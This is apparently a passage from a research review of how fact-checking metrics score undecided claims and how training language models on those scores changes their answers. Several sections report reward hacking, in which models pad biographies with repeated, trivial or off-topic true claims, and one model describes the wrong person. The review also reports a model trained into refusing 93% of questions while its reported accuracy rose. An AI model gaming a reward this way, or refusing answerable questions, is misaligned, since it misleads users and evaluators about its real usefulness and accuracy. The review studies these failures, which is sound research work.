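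| Label | All responses | Biographies only |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 76.2% | 46.0% |
| Refuted | 8.1% | 24.0% |
| Not enough evidence | 9.0% | 10.9% |
| Conflicting evidence | 1.3% | 1.8% |

(The published shares, including small categories omitted here, add up to about 95% overall and 84% for biographies.) Refuted claims were nearly as common overall as claims without enough evidence. In biographies, they were more than twice as common. In VeriScore's study, inconclusive claims outnumbered contradicted ones by 15 to 1. The two studies used different texts and models, so fuller evidence may explain only part of the difference. The annotators also saw FaStFact's verdicts before giving their own, which may have influenced their judgments.

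FaStFact keeps these labels separate but counts both "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" as unsupported in the score. It also has an "unverifiable" label, which lets the judge remove uncheckable claims that the extractor missed. On biographies, FaStFact's verdicts matched the annotators' exact labels 68.7% of the time, and 87.5% of the time once the kinds of unsupported claim were merged. Many disagreements about whether a claim is refuted or merely undecided therefore don't show up in the merged score.

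When Wan and colleagues ran several metrics on their benchmark, VeriScore scored the responses at 0.899, well above the 0.780 from FaStFact and the 0.792 based on human labels. More complete evidence might be expected to raise scores by confirming more claims, but the version of F1@K they used also depends on how closely the number of supported claims matches the number annotators thought a system should extract. Differences in extraction could therefore have raised VeriScore's result even if snippets left many true claims unconfirmed.

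## Training models on scores that count only supported claims

The rule for undecided claims matters more once developers train models on the score, because it then affects what the models write. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward is the share of claims that a search supports, a true claim that the search can't confirm lowers the reward as much as a made-up one does.

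### A reward with three terms

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from August 2025, uses VeriScore's verdicts, so inconclusive claims count as unsupported. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero and slightly favours longer answers, since one supported claim out of one earns 0.5 and nine out of nine earn 0.9. The second term rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the one before. The third term uses a language model as a judge and is meant to stop the trained model from writing accurate but unhelpful answers. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

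The biography of the obscure engineer had six supported claims, one contradicted claim and three inconclusive ones, so its first term is 6/11, or 0.55. Deleting either the contradicted claim or one of the inconclusive claims would raise this to 0.60, even if the inconclusive claim were true.

Adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term only if the probability that the search will support the claim is higher than the term's current expected value. Suppose the model is certain that the engineer won a medal, but a search can confirm only 40% of such medals. Mentioning the medal would lower the expected value from 0.55 to 0.53. Adding that she was an engineer, which any page about her would confirm, would raise it to 0.58.

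The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
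| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because the model added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The paper's main model therefore uses precision and relevance, with λ set to 0.

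That model made about half as many unsupported claims as the untrained one, but the study included no human checks, so we don't know how many of the claims it dropped were false. VeriScore also produced the final scores, although the researchers ran it with different language models in training and testing.

### Five methods under one protocol

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues compared this method, which they call FactGRPO, with four others. They first tried to reproduce each result in its original setup, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on biographies, general instructions and two sets of short questions. The table shows the averages for 490 biographies.

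| Method | What training favours | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | The more precise of two answers | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | Answers that score above the model's own average | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, then refusals | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
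| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance, as above | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers, and refusals when the model lacks the knowledge | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

No method brought a substantial improvement. FAITH had the highest precision, but its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's only significant gain on this benchmark was 0.017 in F1@K on biographies, with irrelevant claims removed.

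This doesn't refute the 2025 results, because Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and adjusted a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. They also trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

KnowRL shows how leaving refusals out of a score can make a model look better. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the model has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. In four of five training runs, the model ended up refusing at least about 97% of questions. The released version refused 93% of 500 test questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the metric excludes refusals.

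### Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues ran their Wikipedia check on biographies from the trained models and the untrained model. Precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that produce long responses. Nearly all the claims supported by the articles also had support on the web, but the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web did. A reward based on these articles would penalize a model for about three fifths of the claims that a web search could confirm.

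The ranking also changed, with FLAME and FactGRPO scoring slightly below the untrained model on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia, significantly so for FactGRPO. The change may have occurred because training had shifted these models towards the well-documented facts that Wikipedia tends to include, but the study did not test this.

Even when a search finds the evidence, the checker can miss it. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims using the search results. Where they agreed with each other, the results supported 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but also 35% of those it had rejected. Using these verdicts as a reward would punish a model for those supported claims as well.

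### Raising the score without adding information

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, had already pointed out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would give a biography perfect precision. They found that models trained to produce repetitive or obvious text could easily score above 80%. To counter this, *Core* selects claims before checking them, dropping any that another claim already implies and giving little weight to those likely to be true of anyone, such as that the subject is a person.

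The biographies in the 2026 comparison contain similar examples:

- **Repeated claims:** FactAlign's biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers yielded two claims that she was a community leader, identical except that one said "an community leader". VeriScore credited both.
- **Trivial claims:** FactGRPO's biography of the singer Mindy Smith listed her songs, and VeriScore accepted bare titles such as "Come to Jesus" as supported claims.
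- **Irrelevant claims:** Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, FactGRPO wrote that it had no information on him and went on to explain that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. Its precision term was 0.93, about what 13 supported claims out of 13 would earn.

In another case, FactGRPO generated a statement that it had little information about Rangi Te Kanawa and described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead. The Suarez and Te Kanawa answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term. Including that term would have made little difference, because it adds at most 0.1 to the score, while precision can add almost 1.

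Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and show that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims. But their figures don't show that training made the problem worse. The untrained model's biographies averaged 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO's. On general instructions, the untrained model averaged 4.0 and FactGRPO averaged 4.4. The relevance filter also removes too much, since human annotators confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

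The 2025 experiments, where win rates fell when the reward left out relevance, give better evidence that training causes the problem. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training Qwen3-8B on VeriScore. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, and it wrote more superficial, general descriptions.

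*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent such padding in a medical model. The penalty treats "refuted" and "uncertain" claims identically, but it groups claims with the same meaning and gives more weight to those central to the answer. It stays small until the model does well on the medical task, because strict penalties can encourage the model to shorten its answers. Models that answer from retrieved documents can also earn a higher reward by copying the text, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defences only change the form of the copying.

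### What each rule encourages

If undecided claims count as errors, a model can raise its precision by leaving out anything a search might not confirm. This favours short answers and well-documented facts. If the score excludes undecided claims, adding unconfirmable detail doesn't lower it, whether the detail is true or invented. A third option is to reward the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. Undecided claims then count as successes, so a model could raise its score by adding inventions that no search can refute.

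| Treatment of undecided claims | Expected effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | Shorter, less detailed answers | Observed, but not with every reward |
| Count as errors | More trivial or irrelevant true statements | Observed |
| Count as errors | Well-documented facts replace obscure ones | Predicted |
| Exclude | Models add unconfirmable detail freely | Predicted |
| Count as successes | More true but less relevant statements | Observed |
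| Count as successes | Models add inventions that no search can refute | Predicted |

The evidence on length is mixed. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, fine-tuning a model on the most precise of ten sample answers reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning on the precision term alone raised the number to 30.0, perhaps partly because adding 1 to the denominator favours longer answers.

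Chen and colleagues tested a reward that does not penalize undecided claims. Their main method gives an answer 1 point if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. After training, the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6 and the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the biographies did not fill up with unconfirmable detail. The AlpacaEval score also barely changed, at 53.9.

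This reward doesn't encourage models to pad their answers, since an extra claim can't raise the score and might contradict a document. It does favour saying little, and when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting away from the original model, the answers became short and uninformative. They also discarded training questions for which they had fewer than three documents, so the model got little training on obscure subjects, where invented claims are hardest to refute. The experiment provides little evidence about whether padding would occur on those subjects.

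Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model raised this reward by making correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. They don't report that it invented details that the search could not refute.

### Training models to leave out what they are unsure of

Some 2026 methods train a model to judge its own claims and leave out the doubtful ones. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have a model list its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, then write an answer that uses only those above a chosen threshold and shows the confidence beside each claim. In training, the target confidence is above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The model therefore learns to be unsure of a claim that lacks evidence rather than treat it as false.

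A later training stage doesn't keep this distinction. Its reward adds 0.4 for each correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for each incorrect one, with no value in between. If inconclusive claims count as incorrect, as they do in VeriScore, making a claim raises the expected reward only if the search has more than a 60% chance of confirming it. The model would therefore earn more reward by leaving out facts with coverage below 0.6, even those it is certain of.

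Accuracy on biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and Wang also report a 39.9% relative improvement over the 2025 method, but they took that method's score of 47.1% from the method's own paper, where the untrained model scored 25.9%. The two evaluations evidently differ, so the comparison isn't fair. The confidence estimates were only moderately good at separating correct claims from incorrect ones. On biographies they scored 0.676, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.691 from the untrained model's word probabilities.

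Liu and Wang trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages because, when they combined the two in one reward, about 95% of the model's confidence values rose above 0.9. Most claims were correct by then, so high confidence nearly always increased the reward.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, label the steps in a model's reasoning instead. A step counts as reliable if VeriScore supports a large enough share of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything from unreliable steps, and the model learns to produce the labels and the shorter answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1@K on five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with about 68 after reinforcement learning on either VeriScore or the contradiction-based reward. With Qwen3-8B, the new method raised the average from 65.6 to 69.1, while those two rewards made almost no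 difference.

The full method shortened answers from three Qwen3 models by 56% to 63%. The labels affect what the model includes. When the researchers relabeled unreliable steps as reliable, answers grew longer, and the opposite change shortened them. But because the labels come from VeriScore, a true step that the search can't confirm counts as unreliable, so the model may learn to omit true facts. The benchmark scores don't measure how often this happens, since they also count unconfirmed facts as errors.

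## FactBench: counting undecided claims as half an error

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts an undecided claim as half an error. Later versions of the paper support this choice with an audit in which two people examined 570 undecided claims and judged slightly more than half of them factual.

FactBench is a set of 1,000 requests that users sent to chatbots, on subjects such as travel plans, medical questions, recipes and graphics cards. The researchers chose requests that had led language models to make many false or undecided claims. They built a checker called VERIFY to find such claims.

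### How VERIFY labels a response

VERIFY uses Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, for every step except the search. The model breaks a response into units and gives each one a type, such as fact, claim, instruction, question or disclaimer. VERIFY keeps only the facts, which are objective statements, and the claims, which may be subjective or depend on context. The model then replaces vague references with names and writes a Google query for each unit. After reading the snippets, it writes a better query, for up to five rounds. Finally, it labels the unit "supported", "unsupported" or "undecidable".

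"Unsupported" here means that the evidence contradicts the unit. In VeriScore, the same word also covers inconclusive claims.

VERIFY also keeps some statements that VeriScore would drop. For example, Llama 3.1 405B generated a statement that a book was "a solid foundation" for understanding Debian, an operating system. VERIFY found a source that described the book as nice but lacking in depth, and labeled the statement "undecidable". No evidence could settle whether a book is a solid foundation, so the statement is uncheckable, but it gets the same label as a checkable claim that the search failed to settle.

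### The hallucination score

VERIFY combines the labels into a hallucination score, where higher is worse:

score = (unsupported + α × undecidable) / √(checkable units)

The weight α is 0.5. In the biography of the obscure engineer, the evidence supported six claims, contradicted one and left three undecided. The score is (1 + 0.5 × 3) / √10, or 0.79. It would be 1.26 if undecided claims counted as full errors and 0.32 if they did not count.

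Because of the square root, the score rises with a response's length even when the proportion of errors stays the same. A biography four times as long with the same proportions would score (4 + 0.5 × 12) / √40, or 1.58, twice as high. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose this so that the many true statements in a long response wouldn't mask its errors. But it also makes the score depend on how much the extractor finds. When people listed the facts in 48 responses, VERIFY's units captured 87% of the facts in Llama 3.1 405B's responses and 74% of those in GPT-4o's. If the two models wrote equally long responses with equal error rates, this difference alone would make Llama's score about 8% higher.

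The paper also reports "factual precision", which uses FActScore's formula. An undecidable unit therefore lowers the score as much as a contradicted one, and α has no effect.

The table shows both measures for three models. The tiers group requests by the strength of the models that first answered them, and the hard tier contains those answered by the strongest models. All three models in the table date from 2024, so the figures are useful only for comparing the scoring rules.

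| Model | Hard: precision | Hard: score | Moderate: precision | Moderate: score | Easy: precision | Easy: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 0.64 | 80.7% | 0.50 | 91.6% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.1% | 0.89 | 75.8% | 0.71 | 89.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.6% | 0.93 | 75.1% | 0.70 | 86.6% | 0.40 |

Llama 405B made fewer contradicted claims than the smaller Llama, but its precision is lower in every tier because more of its units were undecidable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to words such as "solid", "exclusive" and "well-known". A classifier found that 9.4% of Llama 405B's units were subjective, compared with 7.5% for the smaller model. When undecidable units count as half an error, Llama 405B moves very slightly ahead in the moderate tier. Excluding them would probably put it ahead more often.

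### The audit of 570 undecidable units

The audit covered 100 responses, 25 from each of four models. The two annotators agreed on 85.5% of the units.

| Model | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.6% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Average | 57.0% | 43.0% |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues set α to 0.5 based on the average. If the weight is meant to be the probability that an undecidable unit is false, 0.43 would be closer. They also used 0.5 in the first version of the paper, where they argued in the main text only that some true content doesn't appear in search results. The audit may therefore have confirmed a value they had already chosen.

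A rough calculation shows how much the weight matters. The audited responses averaged 5.7 undecidable units. Responses in the paper's separate human study averaged about 28 units in total, so perhaps 20% of units were undecidable. Average precision for the four models in the hard tier was 72%, which leaves about 8% of units contradicted.

| Rule for undecidable units | Error rate with 72 supported, 8 contradicted and 20 undecidable |
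|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 28% |
| Exclude them | 10% |
| Count each as half an error | 18% |
| Use the audited share, 0.43 | 17% |

On these figures, counting undecidable units as half an error comes much closer to the audited result than counting them as full errors or excluding them. Undecidable units were false far more often than the average unit (43% against 17%), but they were still more often true than false. VERIFY confirmed 72 of roughly 83 true claims, so its coverage would be about 0.86.

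### One weight for every model

The average hides a difference between models. Suppose GPT-4o and Llama 405B each make 100 checkable claims, of which the evidence contradicts 8 and leaves 20 undecided. With α at 0.5, both models have 18 errors and a hallucination score of 1.8. If α were instead the share of each model's undecided claims that the audit found false, GPT-4o would have about 14.3 errors and Llama 17.8. By that estimate, the common weight overstates GPT-4o's errors by about 3.7 and Llama's by 0.2.

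Counting undecided claims as half an error can reverse a ranking. If GPT-4o had 22 undecided claims instead of 20, its score would rise to 1.9, making it look worse than Llama, even though its expected number of false claims would be only about 15.

If the 570 units were divided evenly among the models, chance would be unlikely to produce a gap of 17 percentage points between GPT-4o and Llama 405B. But claims in the same response tend to be right or wrong together, and each model produced only 25 responses, so the gap is less certain than it would be if the units were independent.

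The weight α has less influence on which requests enter FactBench. The researchers repeated the selection while raising α in steps of 0.1, and their results imply that at least 87% of the requests would stay the same if α rose from 0.5 to 1. However, the selection used responses from older models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna, none of which were in the audit.

### How people settled what VERIFY could not

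The paper doesn't explain how the audit's annotators reached their verdicts. In the separate human study, annotators searched Google and labelled a unit "factual" if they found support. They used "other" both for refuted units and for units they couldn't settle. If the audit followed the same rule, some of the 43% were still undecided, and the share that was false was below 43%.

For the other 57%, the evidence would then have been on the web, and VERIFY either didn't find it or didn't recognise it. People can open a page, read a table or combine facts from two sites, whereas VERIFY's judge receives only snippets.

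Misreading may explain much of the gap. Amatya and colleagues found that about a third of the claims VeriScore rejected had support in its own search results. When Song and colleagues searched further for 15 claims that people had found inconclusive, they confirmed only one. That sample was small, but the contrast suggests that a better judge would settle many of VERIFY's undecidable units without more searching.

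Human checking is too expensive to use routinely. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim to have three annotators verify it from scratch. At that price, auditing 570 claims would cost about $4,300, and every new model or subject might need its own audit.

### Why FActScore's audit gave a lower figure

When Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts, they could confirm only three. Several differences between the samples help explain why FactBench's figure is so much higher:

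- **Contradicted claims:** FActScore's "Not-supported" label includes facts that Wikipedia contradicts, and a web search will rarely confirm those. VERIFY had already put contradicted claims in a separate class.
- **Subjects:** The 30 facts were about rarely mentioned people. FactBench's designers discarded nearly half of the user requests as too specific and then favoured those of interest to many people. Models know more about such subjects, and the web has more evidence on them.
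- **Wording:** Biographies consist mostly of names, dates and roles. Chat responses also contain statements such as that a book is a solid introduction, and an annotator might accept these after finding one favourable review.

The choice of source should have had the opposite effect. The FActScore facts had failed a check against Wikipedia only, so a web search could still confirm them easily, while FactBench's units had already been through up to five rounds of web search. The other differences must have outweighed this one. A weight based on chat requests would be too lenient for biographies of obscure people, where most unsupported facts were probably false.

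### Letting a model judge from memory

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues ran three other checkers on the same responses. FActScore used the five closest Wikipedia pages for each unit, while SAFE and FactCheck-GPT used Google. If FactCheck-GPT finds no evidence, its underlying model, GPT-3.5, judges the claim from what it learned in training. The table gives factual precision in the hard tier.

| Model that wrote the responses | FActScore | SAFE | VERIFY | FactCheck-GPT |
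|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 67.4% | 75.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.5% | 64.7% | 73.8% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3% | 65.8% | 70.1% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 64.8% | 68.6% | 83.8% |

For GPT-4o, the highest and lowest figures are 30 points apart. Not all of this gap comes from how the checkers treat missing evidence, because they also split the text differently. FActScore splits it into very small units, which can lose the context needed to check them. FactCheck-GPT's units are often whole sentences containing several statements. VERIFY also uses a different language model from the other three.

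The gap between FactCheck-GPT and VERIFY is widest, at 15 points, for Llama 405B, the model with the most undecidable units. One would expect this if GPT-3.5's memory turned many undecided claims into supported ones. FactCheck-GPT also ranks Llama 405B above the smaller Llama in this tier.

One request asked for ways to test prompts on several language models. Llama 405B recommended "LLaMA" as a framework for this and "Prompt Engineering" as a platform. LLaMA is actually a family of models, and prompt engineering is the practice of writing good instructions for them.

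| Unit | FactCheck-GPT | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA supports models from Hugging Face, Google and Microsoft | Supported | Unsupported |
| LLaMA supports multiple input formats | Supported | Undecidable |
| Prompt Engineering is a platform for designing and testing prompts | Supported | Unsupported |
| Prompt Engineering supports testing with models from those companies | Supported | Undecidable |

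On these four units, FactCheck-GPT's labels give a precision of 100% and a hallucination score of 0. VERIFY's labels give a precision of 0% and a hallucination score of (2 + 0.5 × 2) / √4 = 1.5. Even 1.5 may be too low, because the last unit counts as only half an error although it describes a feature of a platform that doesn't exist.

A checker that judges from memory can still do well when most claims are true. In the human study, annotators labelled 4,467 units from 160 responses, and all the checkers judged the same units. FactCheck-GPT had the highest accuracy. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on factual units with its accuracy on other units. If 80 of 100 units are factual, a checker that accepts everything has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. VERIFY beat the other checkers on balanced accuracy by an average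 of 15.7%.

The human labels may have favoured a strict checker. A unit was labelled factual only if both annotators said it was, and "other" if not. The agreement statistics imply that the annotators disagreed on about half of the "other" units, assuming that both used the labels equally often. The study also can't show whether VERIFY distinguishes refuted claims from undecided ones, because "other" covers both.

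A model's memory is a poor substitute for evidence on obscure subjects, because the model has usually seen little about them in training. Pavlíček and colleagues require evidence instead. Their program changes a definite verdict to NEI unless the judge has identified at least one passage that supports the verdict, with a confidence of at least 0.6.

Requiring a passage doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on it. The quotation-and-audit procedure in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* still decided 38 of the 300 claims when it had only evidence written for other claims. The single judge decided 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a larger model to approve the quotations reduced the procedure's number to 25.

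Checkers still disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises users' comments. The checker MiniCheck found no support in the comments for 28.8% of the claims, while a language model acting as judge found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims were unsupported according to both. But both checkers found the highest unsupported rate in finance, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

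### A larger search in 2026

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent audit of undecided claims. The researchers examined four AI research systems, including their own, XCIENTIST, and checked whether each claim matched the cited literature, the code that the system had run or the results of its experiments. A first audit with a fixed budget left 198 records unverifiable. The researchers then had GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, recheck these with web access. It found support for 135 and a mismatch in 35, and left 28 undecided.

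The table pools records from all tasks. The last column adds the new mismatches to those from the first audit. Its lower figure is the total if none of the records still open are mismatches, and its upper figure is the total if all of them are.

| System | Unverifiable at first | Error rate if these count in full | If they count as half | After the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 26 of 362 | 8.0% | 4.4% | 1.1–1.9% |
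| EvoScientist | 56 of 111 | 51.4% | 26.1% | 8.1–16.2% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 51 of 122 | 47.5% | 26.6% | 18.9–24.6% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 65 of 111 | 64.0% | 34.7% | 14.4–22.5% |

Counting undecided claims as half an error is too harsh on all four systems, by very different amounts. Among the records that the wider search settled, from 4% (XCIENTIST) to 36% (AI-Scientist-v2) had a mismatch. AI-Scientist-v2 ranks above EvoScientist if unverifiable records count as full errors, about equal if they count as half, and below it after the wider search.

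These records concern agreement with sources and experiments, so their rates don't apply to chatbot responses. The final labels are also uncertain. When people reviewed 20 selected records, they kept 14 of the model's labels and changed the other six to "supported", five of them after recovering missing records of the experiments.

*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, reports unverified claims separately, so it doesn't have to choose a weight for them. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the agent had no evidence for it and outside evidence refutes it.

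## LLMpedia: undecided claims about obscure subjects

The audits of FActScore and FactBench differ widely on how many undecided claims are true. The question matters most for obscure subjects, where a checker finds little evidence of any kind. In *LLMpedia*, Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski had a model write an encyclopedia from memory and measured how the share of undecided claims grew as the subjects became more obscure. They conclude that the share grew because the sources ran out, not the model's knowledge. But their figures are also consistent with the model getting up to 44% of its claims about the most obscure subjects wrong.

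### Writing and checking the encyclopedia

Saeed and Razniewski started OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model wrote an article about him without searching for anything and marked the names in it that might deserve their own articles. A program removed duplicates and general terms such as "engineer", and the model then wrote about the remaining names. Repeating this produced about a million articles. Fifty-eight subjects were one link away from Bush, and about 508,000 were five links away.

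The prompts specified about 716 words for every subject, the average length of a Wikipedia article. They allowed fewer links for lesser-known subjects, but not a shorter article or a refusal, so the model had to write a full-length article even when it had little information about the subject.

A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article, skipping opinions and vague statements. It then compared them with the subject's full Wikipedia article. A separate check used web pages from 133 vetted domains, such as Britannica, government agencies and major newspapers, and from unlisted sites with endings such as .gov and .edu. The program tried at most three pages per subject.

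LLMpedia searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the generated article could not influence the results. It therefore never searched for a particular fact, so a claim that an engineer had won a medal could stay undecided even if the medal's page listed her.

### Silence never counts as refutation

The judge could refute a claim only if the evidence explicitly contradicted it. In the instructions' example, a claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted by a page that gives the year as 1850, but left undecided by a page that only describes the school's location and courses. A program also searched the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed any refutation explained that way to "insufficient". This changed 2.3% of the refutations.

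This rule prevents a model from refuting true claims after a shallow search, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on molecular biology. But it also leaves many false claims undecided. Saeed and Razniewski show an article from Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, that merges a politician with a basketball player. The politician's Wikipedia page is unlikely to state that he never played basketball, so claims about his sporting career would probably be marked undecided.

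To test the judge, a human expert reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The expert agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. The expert could see each verdict while reviewing it, which may have raised agreement. The published figures are also inconsistent. Agreement of 81.8% means the expert accepted 27 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts, but the paper counts only 24 claims that the expert considered refuted.

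Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements mostly cancel out, so the overall rates are reliable. They did roughly cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but in the encyclopedia "supported" verdicts outnumber "refuted" ones by more than fifty to one. The expert rejected 4 of the 33 "supported" verdicts. If the evidence refuted one of those four claims, the same error rate of one in 33 across the encyclopedia's "supported" verdicts would add about two percentage points to the refuted share, which the judge put at 1.2%.

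### How support falls with distance

The table gives the results of the Wikipedia check. All rates are averages over articles that have a Wikipedia page to compare with.

| Links from Bush | Articles sampled | With a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Undecided | Precision among decided claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 200 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 98.7% |
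| 3 | 200 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 200 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 200 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 200 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 96.5% |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |

The first row covers only ten articles, so its 94.0% is uncertain, but support falls at every later step too. (The paper's abstract gives a support rate of 74.7% on Wikipedia, which doesn't match the 68.4% in its results.)

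In the random sample, 433 subjects had no Wikipedia page. The web search found usable evidence for 311 of them. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% undecided. The other 122 subjects had no usable evidence from either source, so the rates exclude them. Counting all their claims as undecided would give about 57% supported, 1% refuted and 42% undecided across all 1,000 articles.

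### Whether thin sources explain the fall

Saeed and Razniewski call the fall in support a coverage problem rather than hallucination, because the refuted share stayed at 2% or less. A second *LLMpedia* paper, from September 2026, is more cautious in places. It describes the undecided claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell", and warns that some of the encyclopedia's subjects may not exist. But it repeats that the model does not generate more false claims as it moves further from the start.

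The refuted share can't establish this, because a checker needs evidence to refute a claim as well as to support one. At six links, between 56% and 99% of the claims are true, depending on how many of the undecided claims are true. The table shows the coverage (c) and the probability of refuting a false claim (d) that each possibility implies. The middle rows use the 10% and 57% from the FActScore and FactBench audits. Those audits covered other models and other kinds of text, so these rows are only illustrations.

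| Share of undecided claims that are true | Share of all claims that are true | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 57% | 81% | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| All | 99% | 0.57 | 1.00 |

If the refuted claims were the model's only errors, Wikipedia would have to refute every false claim while confirming just 57% of the true ones, which is hard to believe. A weaker version of the paper's view is more plausible. If Wikipedia refutes false claims at the same rate as it confirms true ones (c = d = 0.57), about 98% of the claims are true. The two rates could be equal if the articles consisted mainly of facts with one right answer, such as founding years.

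The disagreement therefore depends on whether d is close to c. Giordano and Razniewski's *Beyond Questions* (2026) provides some evidence that it is not. They asked 20 models to list facts about subjects from Wikipedia, and checked the resulting claims against each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. The contradicted claims were most often about what kind of thing the subject was or where it was, followed by dates, nationalities and birthplaces. One model, for example, gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977 instead of 1970. Most of these details have one right answer. Part of the pattern may arise because models state such details often, but it is also what one would expect if evidence seldom refutes invented awards or influences.

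Several other results suggest that thin sources are only part of the explanation:

- **Errors among decided claims:** Between two links and six, average precision among decided claims fell from 98.7% to 96.5%, so the false share rose from 1.3% to 3.5%. With between 100 and 200 articles at each distance, chance could account for some of this.
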